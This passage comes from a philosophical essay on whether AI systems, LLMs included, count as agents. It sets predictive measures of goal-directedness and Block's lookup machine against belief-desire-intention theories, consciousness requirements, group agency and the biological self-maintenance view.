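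If the robot returns to the old spot, it may be repeating recorded movements, or it may be an agent that wanted to reach that corner rather than the exit. The experimenter could distinguish these by blocking a corridor on the way to the corner. The robot must also be able to detect the change, since even a person who badly wants to leave would walk to the wrong place if they didn't know about it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling and colleagues, 2025) adopts the definition as one part of what it calls functional agency and includes this condition in its wording, under which the system would adapt if it *were aware* that its decisions had different effects.

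Kenton and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding agents in a causal model with two kinds of variable. In the maze, the ordinary variables would be the robot's turns, where it ends up, and whether it gets out. Mechanism variables describe how the ordinary ones behave. Here they would be the robot's rule for turning, the layout, which determines where its turns lead, and the position of the exit. The robot is an agent if changing the layout or the exit's position changes its turning rule.

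*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) objects that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism variable. We can write the same causal model with or without such variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in one version but not the other. The algorithm also assumes that we already know which variables represent what an agent values. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use ordinary causal models and measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, which is closer to Dennett's idea.

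Their measure starts from a candidate goal, expressed as a utility function that scores outcomes. For each level of success that a system could achieve, they find the policy that reaches this level on average and is otherwise as random as possible. Such a policy assumes nothing about the system except how well it does at the goal. They then take whichever of these policies predicts the actual behaviour best and compare it with blind guessing. If every decision has *n* options, and the policy gives probability *q*(*d*) to the decision *d* that the system makes, its goal-directedness is

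max E[ Σ log₂( *n* × *q*(*d*) ) ],

where the sum runs over the decisions, E is the average over the system's behaviour, and the maximum is over the policies just described. The inputs are a causal model of the situation, a choice of which variables are decisions, a description of how the system behaves, and one or more candidate goals.

Suppose each correct turn in our maze scores a point. A robot that turns at random gets 0 bits. One that is right 85% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, gets about 1.15 bits at each junction, or 9.2 in all. One that is always right gets the maximum of 16. But a robot with a tape of the correct route also gets 16 as long as the exit stays where it is. Its score falls sharply only if the model includes the possibility that the exit moves from run to run, so the measure reflects Kenton and colleagues' insight only when the person building the model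 has included that possibility.

### Relative to what?

All of these methods depend on choices someone makes before looking at the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unavoidable, and that whether a thermostat has agency depends on a choice of reference frame. Abel and colleagues start from a definition by Barandiaran and others, which requires an agent to be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its actions, have goals or norms, and adapt. They hold that each of these properties is relative to a frame, and they expect the same of other definitions.

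The thermostat shows why this is plausible. If we draw the boundary around the metal strip inside it, the system just bends when it gets cold, but if we include the boiler and the radiators, it keeps a house warm when somebody leaves a window open. Whether the thermostat adapts also depends on where we draw the boundary. When someone turns the dial, the thermostat responds differently to the same temperature. Its rule has changed if we count the dial as part of the mechanism, but not if we count it as another input. The maze robot raises the same problem. When the exit sign moves and the robot follows it, we can say that the robot has changed its policy or that it has kept to a single policy of following signs. MacDermott and colleagues' complaint about mechanism variables is a technical version of this point.

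*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues against the predictive view, or at least against the idea that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. The paper finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and argues that looking for goals in a system's internal states has problems too. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations instead.

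I think this is too pessimistic. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, but once we choose a frame of reference, everyone gets the same answer. Dennett's view can work the same way. Given a boundary, a set of possible goals and a set of rival mechanisms, it is a matter of fact which hypothesis predicts better. We also can't choose a frame just to get the answer we like, because a bad one yields no useful predictions, as with the lectern.

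The comparison with speed breaks down because physicists have a rule for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has one for agency. Enough evidence will usually bring two observers to agree if they differ only in how plausible they found each hypothesis at the start, but it may not if they have considered different hypotheses. In one of Orseau and colleagues' trials, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. A device explained this path much better than an agent with a single fixed goal, but an agent that could occasionally change goals explained it overwhelmingly better than a device. If the observers disagree about where the system's boundary lies, no amount of data on its behaviour will settle who is right.

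Dennett went further and allowed that two interpretations of the same agent might be equally good. He imagines Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman. Both predict her behavior far better than chance, but they go wrong on different occasions, and each dismisses his own failures as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right, even when they disagree about whether she will take her own life. This is hard to accept about a person but easier to accept about a robot.

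Frame-dependence therefore completes the predictive view more than it refutes it. But on this view, the simple question most people want answered, "Is this AI system an agent?", has no answer until someone specifies which parts of the system they mean, which goals they are considering, and what the alternative explanation is. Two laboratories that specify these differently could test the same product, reach opposite conclusions, and both be right.

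### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block raised an objection that applies whatever frame is chosen, because it grants that the system behaves as the predictive view requires. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always makes sense, perhaps with that side answering as his Aunt Bertha would. The list is unimaginably long but finite. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It does the same with each reply. The machine will answer anything sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers.

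Block used his machine to argue against the view that intelligence is a capacity for sensible behaviour, but it poses just as much of a problem for a predictive account of goals. He argues that one could build a robot on the same principle, with a stored response for every sequence of things it might sense. Moving the exit would not reveal that such a robot only looks up its responses. A robot that replays a tape of one route would fail that test, but one with a stored route for each of the 25 possible exit positions would pass. If the exit can move before every junction, the table has to cover 25^8 sequences of positions, about 150 billion, but a robot with that table would still take the right turn every time. The hypothesis that it wants to reach the exit would predict its behaviour perfectly, although it never works anything out.

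Someone who shares Dennett's view can first reply that such machines can't exist. Block himself considers an estimate of 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. In *True Believers*, Dennett notes that small increases in what a system must handle tend to multiply its internal complexity enormously, so a brain, which is finite and fast, must use some compact and general method. On this reply, rich enough behaviour is excellent evidence that something other than a lookup table produces it.

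Block replies that a definition has to hold in every possible case, even if nobody could build the machine. He is right that if his opponents require an intelligent system to avoid this explosion of stored cases, they concede his point, because they are then defining intelligence partly by what happens inside the system. The defence still works for anyone who treats the explosion as evidence and keeps it out of the definition, but it then leaves open whether the table itself is intelligent.

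A bolder reply is to accept that the lookup robot is an agent. It should pass the test in *Real Patterns*, since "it is trying to reach the exit" is far shorter than the table. Orseau and colleagues seem comfortable with this sort of conclusion. They point out that one of the networks in AlphaGo plays Go well without searching ahead, so a mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves. Assuming that Block's robot wants to enter a building would also help someone who had to keep it out.

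I think the bolder reply is correct about prediction, but that the predictive view still can't account for one of Block's points. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We can predict the man's moves by assuming that he wants to win and plays brilliantly, even though the grandmasters came up with the moves. This makes no difference if we attribute agency only to predict what a system will do next. But if an action has to come from the agent's own reasons, we need to know how the man, or the robot, arrived at the move, and we can't learn that from successful predictions alone.

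## The view that agency requires beliefs, desires and intentions

If an action has to come from the agent's own reasons, we need to know what such a reason is and how it leads to an action. Philosophers worked out the usual answer for human beings, in terms of what people believe, want and intend. Wong notes in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) that philosophers mostly ask which parts of a person's behaviour are actions, such as raising an arm to greet a friend, and which merely happen to her, such as the arm rising after a magnetic pulse to the brain. They rarely ask whether the person is an agent, because nobody doubts it, but with a machine we have to ask that first.

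### Acting for a reason

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), defines an intentional action as one to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer "gives a reason for acting" (quoted in O'Brien, *Actions and questions*). Suppose a woman humming on a train keeps the man beside her awake. If he asks why she is humming, she may say that it calms her nerves. If he asks why she is keeping him awake, she will say that she didn't know she was. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, Anscombe holds that the question doesn't apply when the agent is unaware of doing the thing. The woman is therefore humming intentionally but not intentionally keeping him awake.

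When Donald Davidson wrote about the subject in 1963, many philosophers thought that reasons could not cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus. In the first paper of *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), he argues that anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that their action is of that kind. He calls this attitude and belief together the "primary reason". The attitude can be a sense of duty, a passing fancy or a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint.

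Davidson describes flipping a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerting a prowler. He has done one thing, which we can describe in several ways, but his desire to turn on the light explains it under only some of those descriptions. It gives his reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler.

Davidson's argument that reasons are causes depends on the difference between having a reason and acting on it. A man who visits his rich aunt may be fond of her and also want to inherit her house. Either motive would make the visit sensible, but he may have gone only because of the house. Davidson holds that this "because" is causal, as it is when we say that a bridge collapsed because of the flood.

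Davidson never solved one problem with this theory, which is that a person's desire and belief can cause what they give him a reason to do without his doing it intentionally. In a case he takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. We might deal with this by requiring that events roughly follow the man's plan. In Davidson's own example, however, the unplanned step happens inside the agent. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, but he doesn't loosen it intentionally. Davidson concluded that attitudes must cause an action in the right way for it to be intentional, and said that he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

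Later philosophers have suggested that the movement must be sensitive to the details of what the agent has in mind. If the climber had thought it safer to let the rope out slowly, his fright would have opened his hand just as fast, whereas a man letting go on purpose would have let it out slowly. Philosophers still haven't agreed on a solution, but this suggestion also helps with machines. Even if researchers found states in an AI system that deserved the names "belief" and "desire", and showed that they caused its outputs, that wouldn't be enough to make those outputs intentional actions. Suppose a program has the goal of emptying a folder, but reading the goal makes it crash, and the crash wipes the disk. The goal caused the folder to be emptied, but the program didn't empty it intentionally, just as the climber didn't let go intentionally.

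### Plans, and desires about desires

Beliefs and desires explain the light switch well, but people also decide in advance what to do. Davidson first assumed that he could easily explain intending to do something once he had explained acting with an intention. In a 1978 paper, he starts from the harder case of someone who intends to build a squirrel house but has never deliberated about it and may never start building.

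Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), explains intentions by their role in later thinking. If a woman merely wants to see a film on Friday, an invitation to dinner may outweigh that desire. Once she intends to see it, she stops weighing the question unless something important changes. She has to work out how to get there, and she rules out options that don't fit, such as dinner at the same time. Bratman thinks we need such commitments because we don't have time to reconsider everything, and because other people and our later selves have to be able to rely on our decisions.

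Engineers have built software along these lines. According to Facal, one question at the Montreal symposium was whether concepts from the philosophy of action could be translated into frameworks such as the belief-desire-intention systems of Rao and Georgeff (1991). A program of this kind keeps separate records of the facts it has, the goals it might pursue and the plans it has adopted, and it normally sticks to a plan until the plan succeeds or no longer makes sense. Since a programmer can call any list "intentions", the test is whether the list constrains what the program does next. The same test applies to a plan that an LLM agent writes for itself. If the agent writes that it will fix the failing tests before doing anything else, and then rewrites the documentation because it came across a spelling mistake, the plan has not constrained its actions.

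Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) discusses desires about one's own desires. *Frankfurt's Theory*, an online summary, gives his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and might want to feel their craving, to understand it, without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt was more interested in second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. An addict has one if he takes the drug while wishing that his desire to stop had moved him instead. Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a "wanton". A wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

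Frankfurt counted animals and small children as wantons, meaning that they have desires but no second-order volitions. They plainly act, so agency can't require such volitions, which matter more for responsibility. A capable LLM agent that will work towards whatever goal the prompt contains looks rather like a wanton, if it has desires at all.

### The case that language models fail the test

Anandi Hattiangadi thinks that AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions. According to Facal, she argued in Montreal that current discussions rely on an overly behavioural conception of agency, and she questioned the assumption that a system will become an agent if it becomes intelligent enough. On her view, a system that reproduces statistical patterns may resemble an agent without having the capacities that make agency possible.

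Anscombe distinguishes expressions of intention from estimates of the future by how we justify them. We justify "I'm going to miss the train" with evidence, such as the time, and "I'm going to take the bus" with a reason for taking it. A ticket-buying system that writes "I'll look for seats on Friday" may have a reason to look for seats. Or it may have written the sentence because a helpful assistant would probably write it at that point, in which case the sentence is closer to a forecast of what someone else would intend.

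Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, sets out a case against LLMs in numbered premises. His target is moral responsibility, which he thinks requires a demanding kind of agency:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency. We blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend, but not someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure, because the seizure expresses nothing that she is committed to.
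2. Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take an action as one's own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems based on the transformer, the neural network design behind most LLMs, lack both of the things in premise 2, and so lack free will.
5. Such systems are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

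Intentionality here means being about something. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, she is mistaken. Keshet contrasts her with a thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room. The thermometer is malfunctioning but not mistaken, because the number is about the temperature only for the people who read it. He calls the thermometer's intentionality derived and the woman's intrinsic.

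The third premise is unnecessary, since the conclusion follows from the other three. The first two are plausible for moral responsibility but would be much too strict for agency in general. A dog digging up a bone is acting, even if we don't hold it morally responsible. So the argument depends on the fourth premise, and in particular on the claim that these systems' states have no meaning for the systems themselves.

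Keshet supports that premise partly with an argument about sampling. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and the software usually picks one by a weighted lottery. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers. Keshet argues that this isn't choice, because randomness makes an output unpredictable without making it anyone's own. He is right, but this shows only that the lottery doesn't make the model an agent, not that the model isn't one. A woman who tosses a coin to choose between two films that she has good reason to see still goes to the cinema for a reason. Engineers can turn the lottery off by always taking the most probable token, and surely nobody would think that this changed the model's status, which depends on where the probabilities come from.

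Keshet thinks they come from statistical regularities in text, and that this excludes reasons. He says the same of reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps and may compare several answers before choosing one. In his view, they select by likelihood, consistency or an outside scoring procedure, without recognising any of the steps as a reason. But a statistical description doesn't automatically exclude one in terms of reasons. For example, a full account of the muscles in Davidson's finger would not mention the light, even though he flipped the switch to turn it on.

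His account of training is also incomplete, because it describes only the first stage. He says that models learn by predicting human text and that sampling happens only once training is over. But as Wong notes, after that stage OpenAI refined ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model generates its own answers and becomes more likely to give the kind that people rate highly. This doesn't show that the model wants anything, but it means we can't infer from the first stage alone what the model lacks.

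Keshet's doubts about commitment are harder to answer. A model may assert in one context that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, and he says it can't reconcile the two or treat either as binding. People contradict themselves too, but a friend can remind them of what they said. A model can often reconcile two statements when both are in its prompt, but not when one is from an earlier conversation that the runtime hasn't kept. If commitments have to hold over time, as Bratman thought, this inability is a serious gap, although better storage might narrow it.

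### The case that some machines pass

Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) that reinforcement-learning systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead act for reasons, in a defensible sense of the phrase. In psychologists' terms, their control is goal-directed rather than habitual.

A warehouse robot that has learned to value delivering parcels might have a model that predicts a 90% chance of getting through by the left aisle and 60% by the right, so it goes left. If its camera then detects a fallen shelf on the left, the first figure drops to zero and the robot goes right, without first running into the shelf. The learned value plays the role of Davidson's favourable attitude, and the prediction plays that of the belief. The robot is also a better example of agency than the climber, because its movement depends on what the prediction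 is about. If the shelf had fallen on the right, the robot would have kept left.

There is a good case that the robot acts on reasons in a simple way, though a sceptic can say that its designers gave it the goal. The argument doesn't carry over directly to language models. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, but a trained LLM need not search through predicted outcomes when it writes its next sentence. Anyone defending the view that LLMs have beliefs has to examine how they work internally.

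Researchers have started to look for internal representations in AI models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe work by Li and colleagues, who trained a small GPT-style model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that the model had developed an internal representation of the board, and that altering this representation changed the model's behaviour. Other researchers have found that Llama-2 models encode information about space and time in a fairly simple form.

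Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), use evidence of this sort to argue that LLMs have internal representations according to several leading philosophical theories of representation. They leave open whether LLMs have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would involve. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Goldstein and Harvey Lederman argue that chatbots can have desires if interpretationism, the family of views that includes Dennett's intentional stance, is right. Their argument won't persuade anyone who thinks Block's lookup machine refutes interpretationism, so the work on internal representations is the better answer to Hattiangadi.

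Freire and colleagues point out that being able to read information off a model's internal states doesn't show that the model uses it. The Othello experiment partly answers this objection, because the researchers changed the internal states and observed the effect. But a representation of a board isn't yet a belief, because we would expect a belief to affect many different activities. If researchers changed a ticket-buying system's internal record of a showtime from seven to eight, and it then chose a later bus, moved the dinner booking and gave the user the new time, it would be reasonable to say that it believed the film started at eight. For a desire, we would look for a preference that survives a change of wording and that the system will give something up to satisfy. The current evidence for desires is weaker, since Freire and colleagues report that the value preferences LLMs express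 can be highly sensitive to how the prompt is phrased.

It's less clear what would persuade the sceptics. Hattiangadi objects to inferring intentional states from behaviour, so evidence about internal mechanisms should at least be relevant. Keshet points to the lack of "grounding", a connection through perception and action between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. He allows that models which also process images and sound have some grounding, but says it remains limited and text still dominates. By that argument, better grounding should count in a system's favour.

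Elsewhere Keshet seems to rule this out. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role inside a system. Keshet replies that matching inputs to outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it, but the functionalist claim is about what happens between input and output. He adds that functional organisation isn't enough without "intrinsic significance", which is the point in dispute. If no fact about how a system works could show that its states have this significance, it is hard to see what he could mean by it except consciousness.

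### Whether an agent has to be conscious

A system is conscious in the relevant sense if it has experiences, so that being that system feels like something. The argument that agents must be conscious is that beliefs and desires require experience. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because somebody reads it. If a machine's internal states were also about things only because somebody interpreted them, the machine would have no more beliefs than the list does. On this argument, states can be about things without an interpreter only if they belong to a subject to whom things appear in experience. Desires are said to require experience too, because part of wanting a drink is that the drink seems attractive, and nothing can seem attractive to a system without experience.

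On the other side, reasons seem to explain behaviour without experience. A driver deep in conversation brakes at a red light because she believes that red means stop, although she isn't thinking about it. One can answer that she is conscious and could bring the belief to mind, so the example doesn't show that a wholly unconscious agent is possible. A more direct test is the philosopher David Chalmers's "zombie", an imaginary being that functions exactly as a person does but has no experience. Patricia Gautrin told the Montreal symposium that if agency requires experience, even a highly sophisticated AI system may be excluded from genuine moral agency. She preferred the functionalist position that processing information, evaluating alternatives and making decisions in ethically relevant settings is enough.

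The functionalists have the stronger argument about agency. When a zombie's states register rain and it opens an umbrella, those states have the same causes and effects as ours, and they would lead it to put the umbrella away if the sun came out. We would lose a good explanation if we refused to say that it opened the umbrella to stay dry. Anscombe's requirement that agents be aware of what they are doing doesn't rule this out, because a system could have that information about itself without feeling anything. The case for requiring consciousness is much stronger when we ask whether anything matters to the zombie, or whether we could wrong it.

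Anyone who makes consciousness a condition of agency must either deny, for now, that AI systems are agents or disagree with most of the experts surveyed. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 82% of professional philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that current AI systems were conscious, and about 3% accepted or leaned towards it. That survey predates ChatGPT, but in a more recent one the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, with 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. There is also no generally accepted theory of consciousness, so we would have no agreed way to tell when AI systems had met the condition.

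### Responsibility, and the comparison with companies

Keshet concludes that responsibility for what LLMs do stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them. An opponent can point out that we already hold some things responsible that have no single mind. We blame companies, fine them and expect them to apologise, without supposing that a company feels anything beyond what its staff feel.

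In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to a company isn't just a way of speaking about its staff. Suppose three directors must decide whether to recall a product, and they agree to do so only if a part is faulty and the fault is dangerous.

| | Is the part faulty? | Would the fault be dangerous? | Should we recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
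| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board takes a majority vote on each question, it will hold that the part is faulty, that the fault is dangerous, and that there should be no recall, which contradicts its own rule. To be consistent, it can vote on only the first two questions and accept what follows. It will then recall the product although two of the three directors think it shouldn't, so the decision belongs to the company in a way that it doesn't belong to most of the board. Chai and Railton make the same general point, that an organised group may consist of agents and also be capable of agency in its own right.

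List and Pettit think that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgements about its options, and has control over which one it takes. They do not list experience as a condition, and a capable enough AI system might meet the conditions they do list. The comparison with groups therefore counts against the view that only something with a unified consciousness can be responsible for what it does.

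But a company has people in it, so when a court fines a manufacturer, the directors can understand the judgment and the owners feel the loss. Alexis Morin-Martel, drawing on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, told the Montreal symposium that ordinary social life depends on treating others as answerable, meaning able to explain themselves, apologise and be held to account. A company does these things through its staff. An LLM agent can write an apology, but if a court fined the agent that bought the wrong tickets, the money would come from whoever funded its account.

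Retraining might stop the agent from making the same mistake, but that would not show that the agent was morally responsible for it, just as replacing a faulty brake prevents another accident without showing that the brake was morally responsible for the first. To hold the agent itself responsible in more than name, we would need evidence that it could recognise a criticism as a reason to act differently and continue to do so without reminders.

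## The view that only self-maintaining beings are agents

Many theoretical biologists count a bacterium, but not a chatbot, as an agent, even though a bacterium can't recognise a criticism and has no beliefs or plans of the kind that Davidson and Bratman described. A bacterium has to keep doing things to survive, so events can go well or badly for it, whereas a chatbot's existence doesn't depend on anything it does.

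Later writers on AI have built on the version of this view in *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009). The paper compared definitions of "agent" from robotics, computer science and biology, and found that most of them rely on words such as "action" and "goal", which need explaining just as much. The definitions share the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in some environment. *Defining Agency* drew three conditions from this idea and then asked what sort of organisation could meet them all.

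### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The first condition is individuality, meaning that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A bacterium doesn't need an observer, because its metabolism makes the membrane, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals that the metabolism runs on. Abel and colleagues, who took the 2009 definition as their starting point, hold that any boundary depends on a frame of reference. The bacterium is a hard case for them, because the cell will die if it stops repairing its membrane, wherever an observer draws the boundary.

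Normativity means that some outcomes are good or bad for the system itself, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues don't count the tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease as actions because, although the tremors come from her own body, they aren't directed at any goal of hers. Sugar is good for the bacterium because its metabolism needs it, and a chemical that degrades its membrane is bad for it, regardless of what any biologist decides.

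Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does, and it is the hardest of the three to define. One might say that an agent supplies the energy for its own movements, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. One might look for statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes around it, but a man who dives off a cliff and a man who falls off it look almost the same once they are in the air. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on the idea that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. In symbols,

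dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q.

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. In the third, the system's own state changes one or more of those conditions, p, over some period T. The diver's leg muscles change the conditions from standing on solid ground to free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

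The bacterium does this by changing how it swims. It travels fairly straight for a moment, then reverses the rotation of its flagella, tumbles, and sets off in a new direction. When the sugar around it is getting more concentrated it reverses less often, so on the whole it drifts towards the source. It has no map of the gradient, and all it can register is one quantity rising and falling over time. But it meets all three conditions, which the other cases discussed in 2009 do not:

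| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction serve its own norms? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No: the container holds it together | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No: the water would move anyway | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No: the mother does the work | Yes | No |
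| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full definition describes a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, makes at least one other possible, and would run down if isolated. Such a network is an agent if it adjusts its exchange with its environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going. The definition doesn't mention metabolism or life. Barandiaran and colleagues think that being alive is enough for agency, at least in conditions that call for some adjustment, but that it isn't necessary, since patterns of brain activity or social habits might sustain one another in the same way. They exclude any system that merely optimises a function somebody else has fixed, which is a fair description of most machine learning.

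The definition is stricter than the example of the bacterium suggests. The bacterium in the table adjusts its swimming to the state of its metabolism. Another might swim towards sugar by a fixed mechanism that works the same whether the cell is starving or full, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to classify behaviour of this kind, which includes reflexes. They also admit that the person building the model often decides what counts as changing a condition and what counts as an ordinary interaction, so Abel and colleagues are right about that point at least.

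### Parts that make one another

An enzyme controls a reaction without being used up by it, but enzymes eventually break down, and the cell has to replace them through reactions that other enzymes control. Biologists call this organisational closure, meaning that the parts that control a system's processes also produce one another. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes it in a free-living cell as a loop. Metabolism produces proteins and fats, which fold and assemble properly only if the chemistry inside the cell is right. The cell maintains that chemistry by moving substances through a membrane built from the same proteins and fats. The loop is closed only with respect to control, since matter and energy must keep flowing through it for the cell to stay alive.

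A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. According to Jaeger, an organism goes further by using energy to build constraints, such as enzymes and membranes, which channel energy into building more constraints.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that closure has to unfold over time, and that this is how it leads to agency. A cell's parts act, decay and regenerate at different speeds. If a cell began to replace a vital enzyme only when the last copy had broken down, it might no longer have the means to make one, so to survive it has to start replacing parts before they run out. They call a system an agent when this kind of anticipation also guides how it interacts with its surroundings. They distinguish agency from autonomy, by which they mean the regeneration itself, and from goal-directedness, by which they mean a bias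 towards staying viable.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also think the 2009 account is too permissive, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats all return to a preferred state. This seems unfair to the full definition. A thermostat doesn't meet it, because the switch and the boiler don't produce each other. A flame comes closer, but it doesn't adjust its supply of wax when it is about to go out. Their more useful warning, which other defenders of this view don't always heed, is that having an internal purpose isn't enough by itself to separate every organism from every possible machine.

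### A library that talks

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the 2009 conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. It concludes that a language model isn't an individual, because people build, power and repair it, and its own activity contributes nothing to its upkeep. It is also hard to say whether the individual would be the numbers passing through the network, the network itself, or the chips underneath, which work the same way whatever program they run.

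Language models fail on normativity too. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its error, as measured by a loss function. Engineers choose that function, and it plays no role in how the model runs after training. Barandiaran and Almendros also observe that models can often find the mistakes in their own answers when asked, but otherwise carry on regardless.

Barandiaran and Almendros reach a mixed conclusion about interactional asymmetry. A prompt starts the model, which on its own keeps no memory afterwards. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and has to leave himself notes. But a model's output becomes part of its next input, and in an LLM agent with memory and tools, this gives the model more influence over what happens next. They therefore say that such systems partly escape being merely reactive.

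The observation about mistakes is weaker evidence now than it was. In Anthropic's example of the failing tests, Claude corrects the code without anyone pointing out an error. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the test results are just another prompt, and that nothing happens to Claude if the tests keep failing. That position is consistent, but it makes agency depend on whether the system has anything to lose, so no amount of self-correction would count as evidence of agency.

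They acknowledge that LLMs easily qualify as agents on a rival theory, which treats the mind as the processing of representations. Against that theory, they point to the difference between reaching for a bicycle and being blown into it by the wind. The example shows that actions aren't just events, but Davidson's theory explains this equally well without appealing to self-maintenance.

Barandiaran and Almendros propose that LLMs are "interlocutor automata". An automaton carries out operations without human help but doesn't define its own identity or norms. An LLM can hold a conversation and connects its users to the mass of text it learned from, which is why they call it a "library-that-talks". People with purposes wrote that text, so the model's output resembles purposeful behaviour. Later training keeps that output within limits that people find sensible. On this view, a woman and an LLM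 agent can both carry out the task of buying a cinema ticket, but only the woman performs it as an action.

This description is more generous than it sounds. Barandiaran and Almendros reject the phrase "stochastic parrot", a well-known put-down of language models, partly because it hides how much the models can do and partly because parrots are agents and the models, in their view, are not. They prefer "collective intelligence without agency", much as Barandiaran did in Montreal.

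Jaeger wants to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry" and to drop "AI agent" altogether. He sees two differences between organisms and algorithms besides self-manufacture. First, engineers separate software from hardware so that the same machine can run any program, while in a cell the two are inseparable, because the enzymes that read the genome are themselves made by reading it. Second, algorithms operate in a "small world", where every problem is already well defined, while organisms have to work out what their problems are.

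Progress in language models has weakened the small-world argument. Jaeger wrote in 2023 that algorithms can't deal with ambiguity or ill-defined problems. But Barandiaran and Almendros, who agree with most of his views on biology, report that language models explain jokes, use context when translating and follow loosely worded instructions. This progress doesn't affect his claims about self-manufacture, which don't depend on what the systems can do. He concedes that software can imitate self-production, as mathematicians have known since John von Neumann's work on cellular automata, but he thinks any such simulation must leave something out. One thing it ordinarily leaves out is risk, because the computer keeps running even if a simulated cell fails to repair its membrane.

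### Whose goals are they?

Most of this tradition's case against counting AI systems as agents depends on the claim that an organism's goals are its own, while an AI system gets its goals from someone else. Jaeger writes, "An algorithm's goals are ultimately always imposed from outside." There are three good replies to this claim, and they don't all weaken the same part of the view.

Sebo pointed out in Montreal that people's goals also come partly from biology and upbringing. Parents often have definite plans for their children, so saying that evolution isn't a person with plans for us doesn't answer his point.

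A better answer is that a goal can be one's own without being chosen. The bacterium didn't choose sugar as a goal, but sugar is good for it because it would fall apart without it, however it came to swim that way. If a mutation made it swim towards a poison instead, the poison would be its goal on Dennett's view, since assuming so would predict its path. But swimming there would still be a mistake, because the poison would harm the bacterium. The way the bacterium is organised therefore sets a standard for its behaviour that doesn't depend on its ancestors or on an observer. An LLM agent that books the wrong film isn't harmed by its mistake, although the cardholder loses her evening.

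The same goes for upbringing. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that a norm may come from society, provided the individual adopts it and succeeding or failing affects her. A boy whose parents push him into medicine got the goal from them, but he is the one who suffers if he fails the exams.

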